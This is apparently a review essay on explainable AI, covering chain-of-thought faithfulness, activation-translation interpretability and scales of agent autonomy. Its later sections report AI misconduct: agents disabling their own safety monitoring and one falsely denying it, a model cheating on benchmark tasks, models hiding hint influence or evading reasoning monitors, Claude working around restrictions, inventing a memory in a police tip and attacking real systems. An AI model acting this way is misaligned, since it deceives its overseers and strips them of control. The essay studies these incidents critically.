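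*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) extended the argument to other tasks. It claims that an explanation of a single recommendation leads to complementary performance only when it helps people verify the answer. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and quotes a trustworthy encyclopedia, the reader can check the answer in seconds. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise, the reader still has to look for criticism in the rest. The heat map on the otter's tail had the same weakness, because it showed the ranger a plausible reason for a wrong answer.

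Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five of them, and all five showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, only three showed it, and in those cases people had also achieved it without explanations. This fits the theory, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. A better test would have other people classify the explanations before seeing the results.

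Often no explanation can help people verify an AI's answer. Nobody can check today whether a defendant will commit another crime next year, however clearly the AI shows which factors it used. Fok and Weld suggest that people making such decisions can still use what they know about the AI's past performance. Experienced photographers, for example, know that automatic exposure often fails on snow, so they override it there. The ranger's knowledge about gnawed sticks works the same way, and a cognitive tutorial teaches this kind of knowledge. The verification argument is therefore a good reason to doubt most explanations of single answers, but not the value of teaching people where an AI fails.

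Fok and Weld also object to calling reliance inappropriate whenever the advice turns out to be wrong. If a person is right 60 percent of the time and an AI 99.999 percent, the person should usually accept the AI's advice, even though it will occasionally be wrong. Fok and Weld prefer to judge whether the person followed the better strategy given the information available at the time. By that standard, some over-reliance is reasonable, and a designer who tried to eliminate it could make decisions worse.

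### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Tim Miller, whose earlier account of explanation drew on how people explain things to each other, proposed a larger change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Under his proposal, which he calls evaluative AI, the AI would give evidence for and against whatever hypotheses the user is considering, instead of recommending an answer and justifying it.

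One way to calculate such evidence is to compare how often a feature occurs when a hypothesis is true and when it is false. Suppose gnawed sticks appear in 40 percent of a classifier's training photographs of beavers but only 4 percent of those of otters. The sticks are ten-to-one evidence for a beaver over an otter. If the ranger suspected an otter, the program would list the tapering tail as evidence for her idea and the sticks as evidence against it. It would still give the sticks too much weight when an otter swam past a beaver's dam, but she could see this and ignore the sticks.

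In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of the proposal. People who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who got a recommendation. They also did better than people who got only an explanation. The method slightly increased under-reliance compared with a recommendation. The gain in accuracy is encouraging because Buçinca and colleagues' prompts had reduced over-reliance without improving accuracy. Miller helped test his own idea, so an independent replication would be valuable. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the method to pictures of possible skin cancers, showing users the evidence for and against different diagnoses.

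This approach is closer to the psychologists' view of users as people who work things out. It also takes effort, and Miller acknowledges that recommendations may be better for making decisions at scale.

### Feedback and teaching

The weak average effect of explanations fits the psychologists' criticism of XAI, but it does not show that their alternatives work better. The effect could also be weak because people avoid the effort of checking, or because they already get most of the information they need from the AI's confidence. Haag's meta-analysis cannot settle this because it excluded studies in which people got explanations only after a task, to help them with the next one, and studies in which they had to predict the AI's output. Both kinds of study bear closely on teaching.

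In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis and found a similar gap, with only 10 including experiments that told participants the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment had no practice and about 30 cases, so participants had little chance to learn when they could rely on the AI.

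People and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone when people received both explanations and feedback (0.30), although the uncertainty range included zero. They did worse when people received explanations but no feedback (−0.31). Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback whether the AI is reliable. This is plausible, but no experiment in their analysis gave feedback to only some participants, so other differences between the studies could explain the results.

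Bansal and colleagues gave participants feedback after every answer, and the participants outperformed the AI. But they did about as well when they saw the AI's confidence without an explanation, so their success does not show that the explanations contributed. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Rieger and colleagues, who reported that explaining an AI's weaknesses improved joint performance in a control task. Explaining weaknesses is closer to what the psychologists recommend than explaining why the AI gave a particular answer.

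Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues compared heat maps with the kind of explanation an expert might give in *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning* (2022). In their experiment, 336 students learned to tell apart pairs of similar birds, such as Western and Clark's grebes. After each guess, all the students learned the right answer. Some also saw a photograph with labeled arrows pointing to the distinguishing features, as in a bird guide, and others saw a heat map of the same features. The researchers drew the heat maps by hand, so a poor algorithm could not be the cause of a bad result.

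Students with labeled arrows needed significantly fewer tries to get nine out of ten right. Those with heat maps learned no faster than those who got only the right answer. The heat maps showed where to look but, unlike the labeled arrows, not what to notice about each part of the bird.

This is good evidence that heat maps are a poor way to teach people about birds. But the students had no AI advice to accept or reject, so Pazzani and colleagues did not test whether labeled arrows would help anyone catch an AI's mistakes. Clear labels might make a wrong answer more persuasive, as explanations did in Bansal and colleagues' experiment with beer reviews.

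## When language models explain themselves, 2023 to 2026

In most of these experiments, the explanation was a fixed picture or text, and participants could not ask the AI about it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, removed that limit. Earlier attempts at conversational XAI had relied on rules, templates and banks of prepared questions. A language model can respond to any question in ordinary words, use earlier parts of the conversation, and rewrite its answer for different readers, such as a child or a biologist.

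Suppose the ranger shows a chatbot her photograph of the otter beside the gnawed sticks, and it also calls the animal a beaver. She can ask why, object that the tail tapers, and ask whether it would have answered differently without the sticks. The chatbot's replies are self-explanations, a language model's own accounts of why it gave an answer.

### Reasons written before and after the answer

A language model writes each piece of its output based on the text before it, so an explanation that comes after an answer cannot have helped produce that answer. The explanation may still describe the real causes, but it could also be a plausible reason unrelated to them.

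Reasoning written before the answer, known as a chain of thought, is different because it can affect the answer. Users first got models to produce it by adding "Let's think step by step" to their questions. Developers now train reasoning models to write long chains of thought.

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues stopped it early or inserted mistakes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models could still reach the right answer. That suggests some of the written steps were unnecessary, although a model might also have corrected an inserted mistake without mentioning it.

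### Does dialogue answer the critics?

The psychologists in DARPA's program had argued that explanation is an interaction, and in 2020 they thought meaningful dialogue was still out of reach for XAI. Language models now provide that dialogue. A user can ask a chatbot all ten questions on Hoffman and colleagues' list, including what to do if it gets something wrong, and keep asking until she is satisfied. If the critics' complaint was that XAI systems give everyone the same fixed message, developers have largely addressed that complaint.

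Fok and Weld's point about verification is another argument for self-explanations. Someone who checks every step of a mathematical proof has good reason to accept the result, even if the model reached it another way.

Checking the answer doesn't help a user who wants to know about the model itself, such as which of her remarks influenced it or when it is likely to fail. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that self-explanations are not really explanations, because they do not accurately reflect the process behind the output. This standard is stricter than the psychologists', whose checklist for good explanations has no item about truth. Someone who defines explanation only as a successful interaction would have trouble objecting to a false account that satisfied everyone. The psychologists' better answer is to insist on testing what users can predict.

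In a dialogue, the explainer also has to judge correctly what the listener already believes. When the ranger asks "Why a beaver?", she may want to know what a beaver looks like, or why the model ignored the tail. A person who knew her would probably guess that she meant the tail. A chatbot can ask which she means, but if it guesses and is wrong, it may give her a long, clear description of a beaver.

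### Influences that the explanation leaves out

To test whether a self-explanation is faithful to what produced the answer, researchers usually plant a cue in the question and look for it in the explanation.

Turpin and colleagues published the best-known early test in 2023. In one version, they gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions, with the options ordered so that the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on the next question even when it was wrong, and wrote reasoning that supported it without mentioning the pattern. Such cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 tasks. The models were GPT-3.5 and the first version of Claude, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

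Reasoning models more often report what influenced their answers. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) put cues into general-knowledge questions and looked at cases where a cue had influenced the answer. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence in 59 percent of these cases, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

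*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was less encouraging. The researchers gave models the same questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored a particular option. When the hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. R1's scores in the two studies are not directly comparable because the studies used partly different hints and questions.

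How much these rates matter depends on how often a cue changes the answer. Suppose a user's opinion sways 20 of a model's 100 answers, and the model's explanations mention the opinion only when it had an effect. At R1's rate of 59 percent, about 12 answers would come with a warning, and about eight of the other 88, or 9 percent, would still be swayed. At a rate of 7 percent, 19 percent of the answers without a warning would be swayed, hardly better than the original 20 percent. R1's reasoning would therefore be well worth reading in this example, but a reader could not assume that an answer without a warning was unaffected.

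A single rate of acknowledging hints can also hide large differences between kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. For a user worried about mistakes, this is better than the reverse. But a user who never learns that a good answer came from a hint will expect too much of the model on puzzles without one.

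*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Any usable explanation omits most of the causes, as Miller found when he studied how people explain things. If a hint only prompted a model to consider an option, and the model then checked that option properly, the written check may be the part that matters. This defense is weaker when the text contradicts the evidence. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that researchers have documented reasoning models that denied seeing any hint while demonstrably using it.

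A model's final answer may also differ from the reasoning it wrote while working. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies this gap. A user who sees only the answer will miss a warning that appears only in the reasoning.

### A prediction test for self-explanations

A user may learn nothing even from a faithful explanation, so researchers have adapted the prediction test. A person reads a model's answer and explanation, then predicts how the model will answer a changed version of the question. Chen and colleagues set out the method in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). An explanation is precise if the predictions people make from it match what the model does, and general if it also shows how the model will answer questions other than the original.

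Suppose the ranger tells a chatbot that a trail is under 40 centimeters of water, that the park's limit is 30, and that the head ranger wants to close the trail. The chatbot recommends closing it "because the water is above the limit", but it is actually just agreeing with the head ranger. The table shows four changed versions of the question. Without the explanation, the ranger expects the model to repeat its first answer each time, but with it she predicts the answers by applying the 30-centimeter limit.

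| Changed question | Prediction without explanation | Prediction with explanation | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cm, head ranger wants to close | Close | Close | Close |
| 20 cm, head ranger wants to close | Close | Open | Close |
| 40 cm, head ranger wants to open | Close | Close | Open |
| 20 cm, head ranger wants to open | Close | Open | Open |
| **Correct predictions** | **2 of 4** | **2 of 4** | |

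The explanation has not improved her score, though she would probably feel that she understood the model better. The result also depends on which questions the researcher asks. The explanation would have raised her score from one to two out of two if he had asked only the first and last questions, where the depth and the head ranger's wishes lead to the same answer, and lowered it from one to zero if he had asked only the middle two. If he had asked about a fallen tree instead of water, she could not have used the explanation.

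Chen and colleagues found that explanations from models of the time had low precision. Explanations that people found more plausible were not more precise, so training a model to write explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more informative.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) repeated the test with 28 volunteers and yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. GPT-4 had answered the questions and explained its answers. The volunteers predicted its answers to changed versions of the questions, first without seeing the explanation and then with it.

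| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the prediction (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Correct, all changed questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Correct, where the change added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Correct, where the change reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |

The explanations made people much more confident but barely more accurate. The overall gain is about 15 correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. On questions that reversed an assumption, the volunteers did worse than a coin toss even with the explanation. Hoffman and colleagues had warned that explanations can satisfy users but leave them with a poor mental model, and this looks like a mild case. No group saw the questions twice without explanations, so part of the rise in confidence may come from seeing each question a second time.

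Hong and Roth are more positive, concluding that self-explanations can help users understand a model even if they are not faithful. The volunteers' written comments show how. People predicted the model's answer well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question, but struggled when the new question changed a condition the explanation had not covered. One volunteer read that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737 "if all conditions align", and then had no idea what GPT-4 would answer once a condition changed. Others abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that did not affect the model's next answer.

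The study also compared explanations written before and after the answer, using other language models as judges in place of people. A stronger judge's accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points and a weaker one's by 31. The timing of the explanation made almost no difference, so reasoning that could have influenced the answer was no more useful for prediction than a justification added later.

However, the judges are a poor substitute for people. On the questions that the volunteers answered, the judges' predictions matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. This is indirect evidence that language models also have trouble anticipating what a person will conclude from an explanation. The study was small and the models it tested are now old, and newer ones may be much better at this.

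### Who has applied the critics' ideas

Hoffman, Klein, Mueller and Clancey based their account of explanation on earlier systems, and other researchers ran the experiments that extend it to language models. Hong and Roth cite the 2018 metrics paper for the idea that an explanation should be useful to its reader, but they took their test from machine-learning researchers. Linja's rule about splitting up questions for ChatGPT is closer to a direct application of the account, but it is untested.

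Marvin Kopka and Markus Feufel used ideas from naturalistic decision making to try to improve chatbots' advice on whether to seek medical care. Chatbots tend to recommend professional or emergency care even for minor complaints, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Reasoning like a human*. Kopka and Feufel wrote prompts based on Klein's account of how experts recognize a situation and on the Data/Frame model, then tested them on 10 ChatGPT models. A model that follows these prompts may write reasoning that sounds like an experienced nurse's, but this would not show that it decides as a nurse does.

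### Translating internal activity into text

If a model's own account is unreliable, one alternative is to look inside the model. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) argues that a large language model has so many internal settings that interpreting them is unlikely to produce anything most people can understand and act on. Anthropic's researchers have since tried using language models to do the interpreting.

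A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two modified copies of a model as a pair. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. A closer match indicates that the text preserved more of the information in the activation.

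They use the average squared error to score how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals. A score of 0 means the rebuilt activations are no closer to the originals than if the second copy had always guessed the average activation, and 1 means an exact match. Initial training on summaries of text gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The texts still lose at least a fifth of the variation in the activations, and they can score well without being readable or true.

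The researchers also checked the texts by editing them. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it", and the translated activations suggested that it already planned to rhyme with "rabbit". When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the translation, along with related words, and fed the difference back into the model, it often ended the second line with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, but a heat map of the otter's tail would have failed a similar test.

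The translations also contain things the model never wrote. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude suspected a test on 26 percent of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with under 1 percent of real conversations. Nobody can check such a suspicion directly, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that the signs became less common when they made the test material more realistic, as one would expect if the signs reflected real suspicion.

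In another test, an automated investigator had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded less than 3 percent of the time without the translations and still only 12 to 15 percent of the time with them.

The translations can be wrong, too. One mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such inventions usually get the theme right and the details wrong, and that claims repeated across neighboring words are more likely to be true. A reader can catch an invented phrase by looking at the original text, but can't check a claim about what the model was planning that way. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and confirm them with independent methods, much as expert forecasters do with radar.

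Models may also have some ability to report on their own activity without a translator. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the pattern for a concept to models' activations and asked whether they noticed anything. The best model named the concept about 20 percent of the time, so users have little reason to rely on such reports.

Other tools produce single concepts instead of sentences. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved method for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. They report that it reveals the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions, but ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

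In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, no longer aimed mainly to understand fully how the models work. The team had begun to focus more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including ways to monitor a model by inspecting its activations directly.

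The same update explains why the team considers such monitoring urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, readers will learn less from the chain of thought about how a model reached its answer, even if everything in it is true. Translations might give Anthropic's researchers some of the missing information, because they can see the activations. The ranger can't see them, but she can still crop the sticks out of her photograph and ask again.

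## Claims of autonomy for AI agents, 2023 to 2026

An AI agent is a program that connects a language model to tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, so that the model can do a job over many steps. Researchers have mostly gone back to using levels to describe how autonomous an agent is, despite the long dispute over levels of automation.

### Levels named after roles

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, rate an AI system's performance against skilled adults and its generality by the range of tasks it can do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks. They rate autonomy separately because more capable systems "unlock" new ways of working with people but do not determine which one people choose. For example, someone taking a driving test may have to drive without automation, however capable it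 is.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's developers designed it to work without its user. It names each level after the user's role.

| Level | The AI's role (Morris and colleagues) | The user's role (Feng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | – |
| 1 | Tool | Operator |
| 2 | Consultant | Collaborator |
| 3 | Collaborator | Consultant |
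| 4 | Expert | Approver |
| 5 | Agent | Observer |

The two scales are easy to confuse. At level 3 of the first scale, the person and the AI are equal partners, but at level 3 of the second, the agent leads and asks the person for advice.

Feng and colleagues show one agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and computer, and the same request to research the economic impact of generative AI. At level 1, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. At level 4, the agent does the research and asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. At level 5, the user can read a log and press an emergency off switch. Since the machine is the same each time, the level is a measure of the permission the developer has granted rather than a property of the machine.

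Morris and colleagues come closer to rating the person and machine together, since their levels describe a working relationship, such as a chess player training with a program. But they also list how capable an AI would probably have to be for each level, so their scale still depends partly on the machine's own capability.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes another kind of scale, based on the tasks an agent can perform. The top level of one such scale is a system "able to perform all tasks without oversight or control". This definition combines self-sufficiency (managing without help) with self-directedness (freedom from outside control), which Bradshaw and colleagues had separated in 2013. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) avoids this problem by using separate sets of levels for supervision and capability.

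Other recent scales mostly measure what people allow AI to do. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses Feng and colleagues' levels to sort a company's agents by risk. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) grades the AI's authority, including whether it may start tasks itself, and relates the grades to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale. The levels in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describe how much people intervene in research, and the paper states that they do not measure intelligence.

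These scales mostly avoid treating autonomy as a component of the machine, but a single number still cannot describe a job with many functions. For example, an agent may search the web freely but need approval to spend money. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the user of a level 4 agent can list the actions that need approval, and this list is more informative than the level number.

### METR's time horizon

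METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on most of 170 software and research tasks and estimated the rest. The tasks ranged from a second to 30 hours. Agents then tried each task about eight times. For each agent, the researchers fitted a curve:

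chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply the agent's success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and gives 0.5 for zero, so the agent has a 50 percent chance of success when t equals h, its time horizon. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (2025) had one of about 110 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months.

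This measures self-sufficiency, or how well an agent, meaning a model and the software that lets it use tools, performs without help. It does not show whether anyone should let the agent work that way.

A horizon of 110 minutes also does not mean that the agent can be trusted with every task of that length. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons for 80 percent success were four to six times shorter than those for 50 percent success. If an agent had a 50 percent horizon of 10 hours and an 80 percent horizon of two hours, its 95 percent horizon on the same curve would be about 20 minutes. That figure is an extrapolation, since METR had too few tasks to measure such high success rates confidently, but it shows why one success on a long task is little evidence that an agent is reliable at that length, as Doyle's Catch would suggest.

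The human times depend on who does the task. When METR tested agents on problems in its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A fix that takes a maintainer 20 minutes could therefore count as a task of 100 minutes to six hours. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Agents also did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those in changing environments, than on tidier tasks of the same length.

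In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed the performance of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The score also depends on the tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and reported that this was one of the main reasons its estimates changed. The larger set still has only five tasks that take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists current figures for public models only and may omit some of them.

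A single time-horizon figure can leave out a lot. Metavert reports that METR calculated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in three ways because the model cheated on some tasks.

| How METR counted the cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure | About 11 hours |
| Left out | About 71 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The differences between them reflect both the agent's skill and what it does when a rule makes a task harder. Someone deciding whether to leave the agent unsupervised would want to know how often it cheated as well as how long a task it could finish.

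### One agent in four set-ups

Suppose the ranger's park has an agent count the animals in the park's camera photographs each week and post the totals online. The agent's model stays the same throughout, but its tools and permissions change.

| Set-up | Self-sufficiency | Self-directedness | Level (Feng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps when the ranger asks, but cannot open the photographs | Low | Low | 1 |
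| Opens the photographs and counts, but needs approval to post | High | Low | 4 |
| Opens the photographs, counts and posts | High | High | 5 |
| Counts and posts, but has lost access to half the cameras | Low | High | 5 |

A published time horizon for the model would be the same in every row. The user-role level differs between the second and third set-ups but is the same for the third and fourth, even though the agent in the fourth posts totals that leave out half the park. Neither score identifies the most dangerous arrangement, labelled over-trust in the two-axis diagram.

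Supervision can change while the settings stay the same. If the ranger approves every post without looking, the second set-up becomes the third in practice. Feng and colleagues worry about this "rubber stamping", and Hawley had observed it in poorly trained Patriot crews.

Feng and colleagues propose testing an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first tries a set of tasks alone and gets level 5 if it reaches a pass mark. If it fails, a standby user gives it more and more help until it passes, and the help it needed determines its level. This doesn't quite match their definition of autonomy as how much independence the developers designed into the agent, because the test also depends on how much independence the agent can handle. The agent in the fourth set-up would fail alone and get a low level, although it is free to post whatever it likes.

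The mismatch could be useful if evaluators reported both levels, since a gap between them could reveal over-trust or under-reliance.

### The 2013 forecast

In 2013, Bradshaw and colleagues predicted that "for the foreseeable future" even the best machines would lack generality in how they reason, adapt, deal with people and sense their surroundings, though they might have depth. They set no date, but two results from 2026 are a reasonable test of the prediction.

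The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. The projects come from many trades, so that score is evidence of generality. Few human freelancers could match it, since most specialize and an animator, for example, seldom draws up building plans.

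The other result is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours. The solution is a greater achievement but weaker evidence against the forecast, because it demonstrates depth, which Bradshaw and colleagues had conceded. It also counts against their argument that the hardest deployments of autonomous machines had all relied on expert people, but the strength of that evidence depends on what people contributed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen it.

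The forecast was therefore wrong about reasoning and at least partly wrong about adaptability. One model now does reasoning work that used to need many kinds of specialist. Neither result is much evidence about social or sensory abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition, so nobody can say precisely how much of the gap remains.

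The claim that automation changes people's work, and doesn't just replace it, has held up better. A client who gave the freelance agent 100 such projects would get about 59 results below a professional's standard and would have to find out which ones. Clients will have less checking to do as agents improve, and some may eventually stop. The Navier–Stokes proof was easier to trust because a computer could check it, but few freelance projects come with such a check.

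The claim that autonomy belongs to a whole system also applies when machines make up most of the system. Measuring one agent's time horizon would not show what 10,000 agents could do together in 88 hours.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In 2023, Morris and colleagues listed fully autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked". They assumed that a fully autonomous agent would know when to consult people. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which agents had failed to consult people.

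OpenAI's two cases came from internal coding jobs. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an agent doing a repair on October 3 turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. It had treated an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to disable the alerts. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that another agent had removed monitoring from a program while moving it. The agent then told its user that it had not removed the monitoring. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

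In both cases, the agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence and said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. It is treating the incidents partly as a problem of permissions, by working to make monitoring harder for models to disable, and partly as a problem with the models themselves, by developing tests of whether they tend to evade monitoring. The Korea Times adds that OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off, which exposed a gap in its oversight.

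The permissions were clearly part of the problem, because they let an agent with an ordinary coding job change the system that was supposed to watch it. That would be a weakness even if the agent had only misunderstood its instructions. But the permissions do not explain the false denial. Nothing in the work required it, just as nothing in the second officer's work required him to report that he had seen the buoy.

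Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies, in which Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, or worked around restrictions on data and on its own browsing tool. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

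In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to remember someone who matched the description. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Anthropic then restricted some kinds of internet access during testing. The same message would have reached nobody on a mock website, so the consequences came from the internet access. But the model invented the memory, and a model that does this would be a poor choice for any job that involves reporting facts.

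### What the model carries with it

The best reply to the cognitive systems engineers is that some abilities and dispositions belong to the model and stay with it from one setting to another. Anthropic's earlier incidents, in which four Claude models reached real systems during cybersecurity exercises, are close to an experiment on this. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* quotes Anthropic's explanation that someone had misconfigured the test. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was online.

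Claude Mythos 5 still attacked the systems after Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that they were real, and it acknowledged that real harm was more likely. The misleading information therefore doesn't fully explain the attack, although the rest of the setting stayed the same, including the instruction to carry out an attack. Anthropic also thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. The disposition therefore belongs to the model, but an accurate description of it has to include these conditions.

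Comparing two models on the same work also shows what each contributes. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misbehavior about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found Astra less likely to break security and safety restrictions overall. In Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Amelia Glaese, a research vice president at OpenAI, says the company took care to teach Astra "to stay in bounds of what the user intended".

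This would matter to a buyer choosing between the two models, but the number of incidents to expect also depends on use. If a company replaces one model with another that misbehaves half as often per task, then gives it four times as many tasks, it should expect twice as many incidents. The monitors may also have missed some misbehavior. OpenAI found that Astra could evade monitors of its written reasoning, mostly in tests that told it to try. If it sometimes did so without being told, that could explain some of the drop in flags.

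Measures of ability are also useful because an administrator can change an agent's permissions in a minute. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that needs a user to click "approve". The second scores lower on autonomy, but the risks are similar. Anyone assessing the worst case should therefore test what the model can do without its current restrictions.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who research human-computer interaction, argue in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* that developers should not judge agents only by the tasks they can complete alone. This view is close to that of cognitive systems engineers. Their 14 design principles cover the first meeting between person and agent, their work together, changes over time, and what happens when things go wrong. They use nine agent systems to illustrate the principles, but do not test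 whether following the principles improves the work.

Feng and colleagues proposed an "autonomy certificate", in which an independent body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given a particular model, set of tools and environment. If any of these changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate. A coding agent that gained access to its own alert settings, for example, would need a new one.
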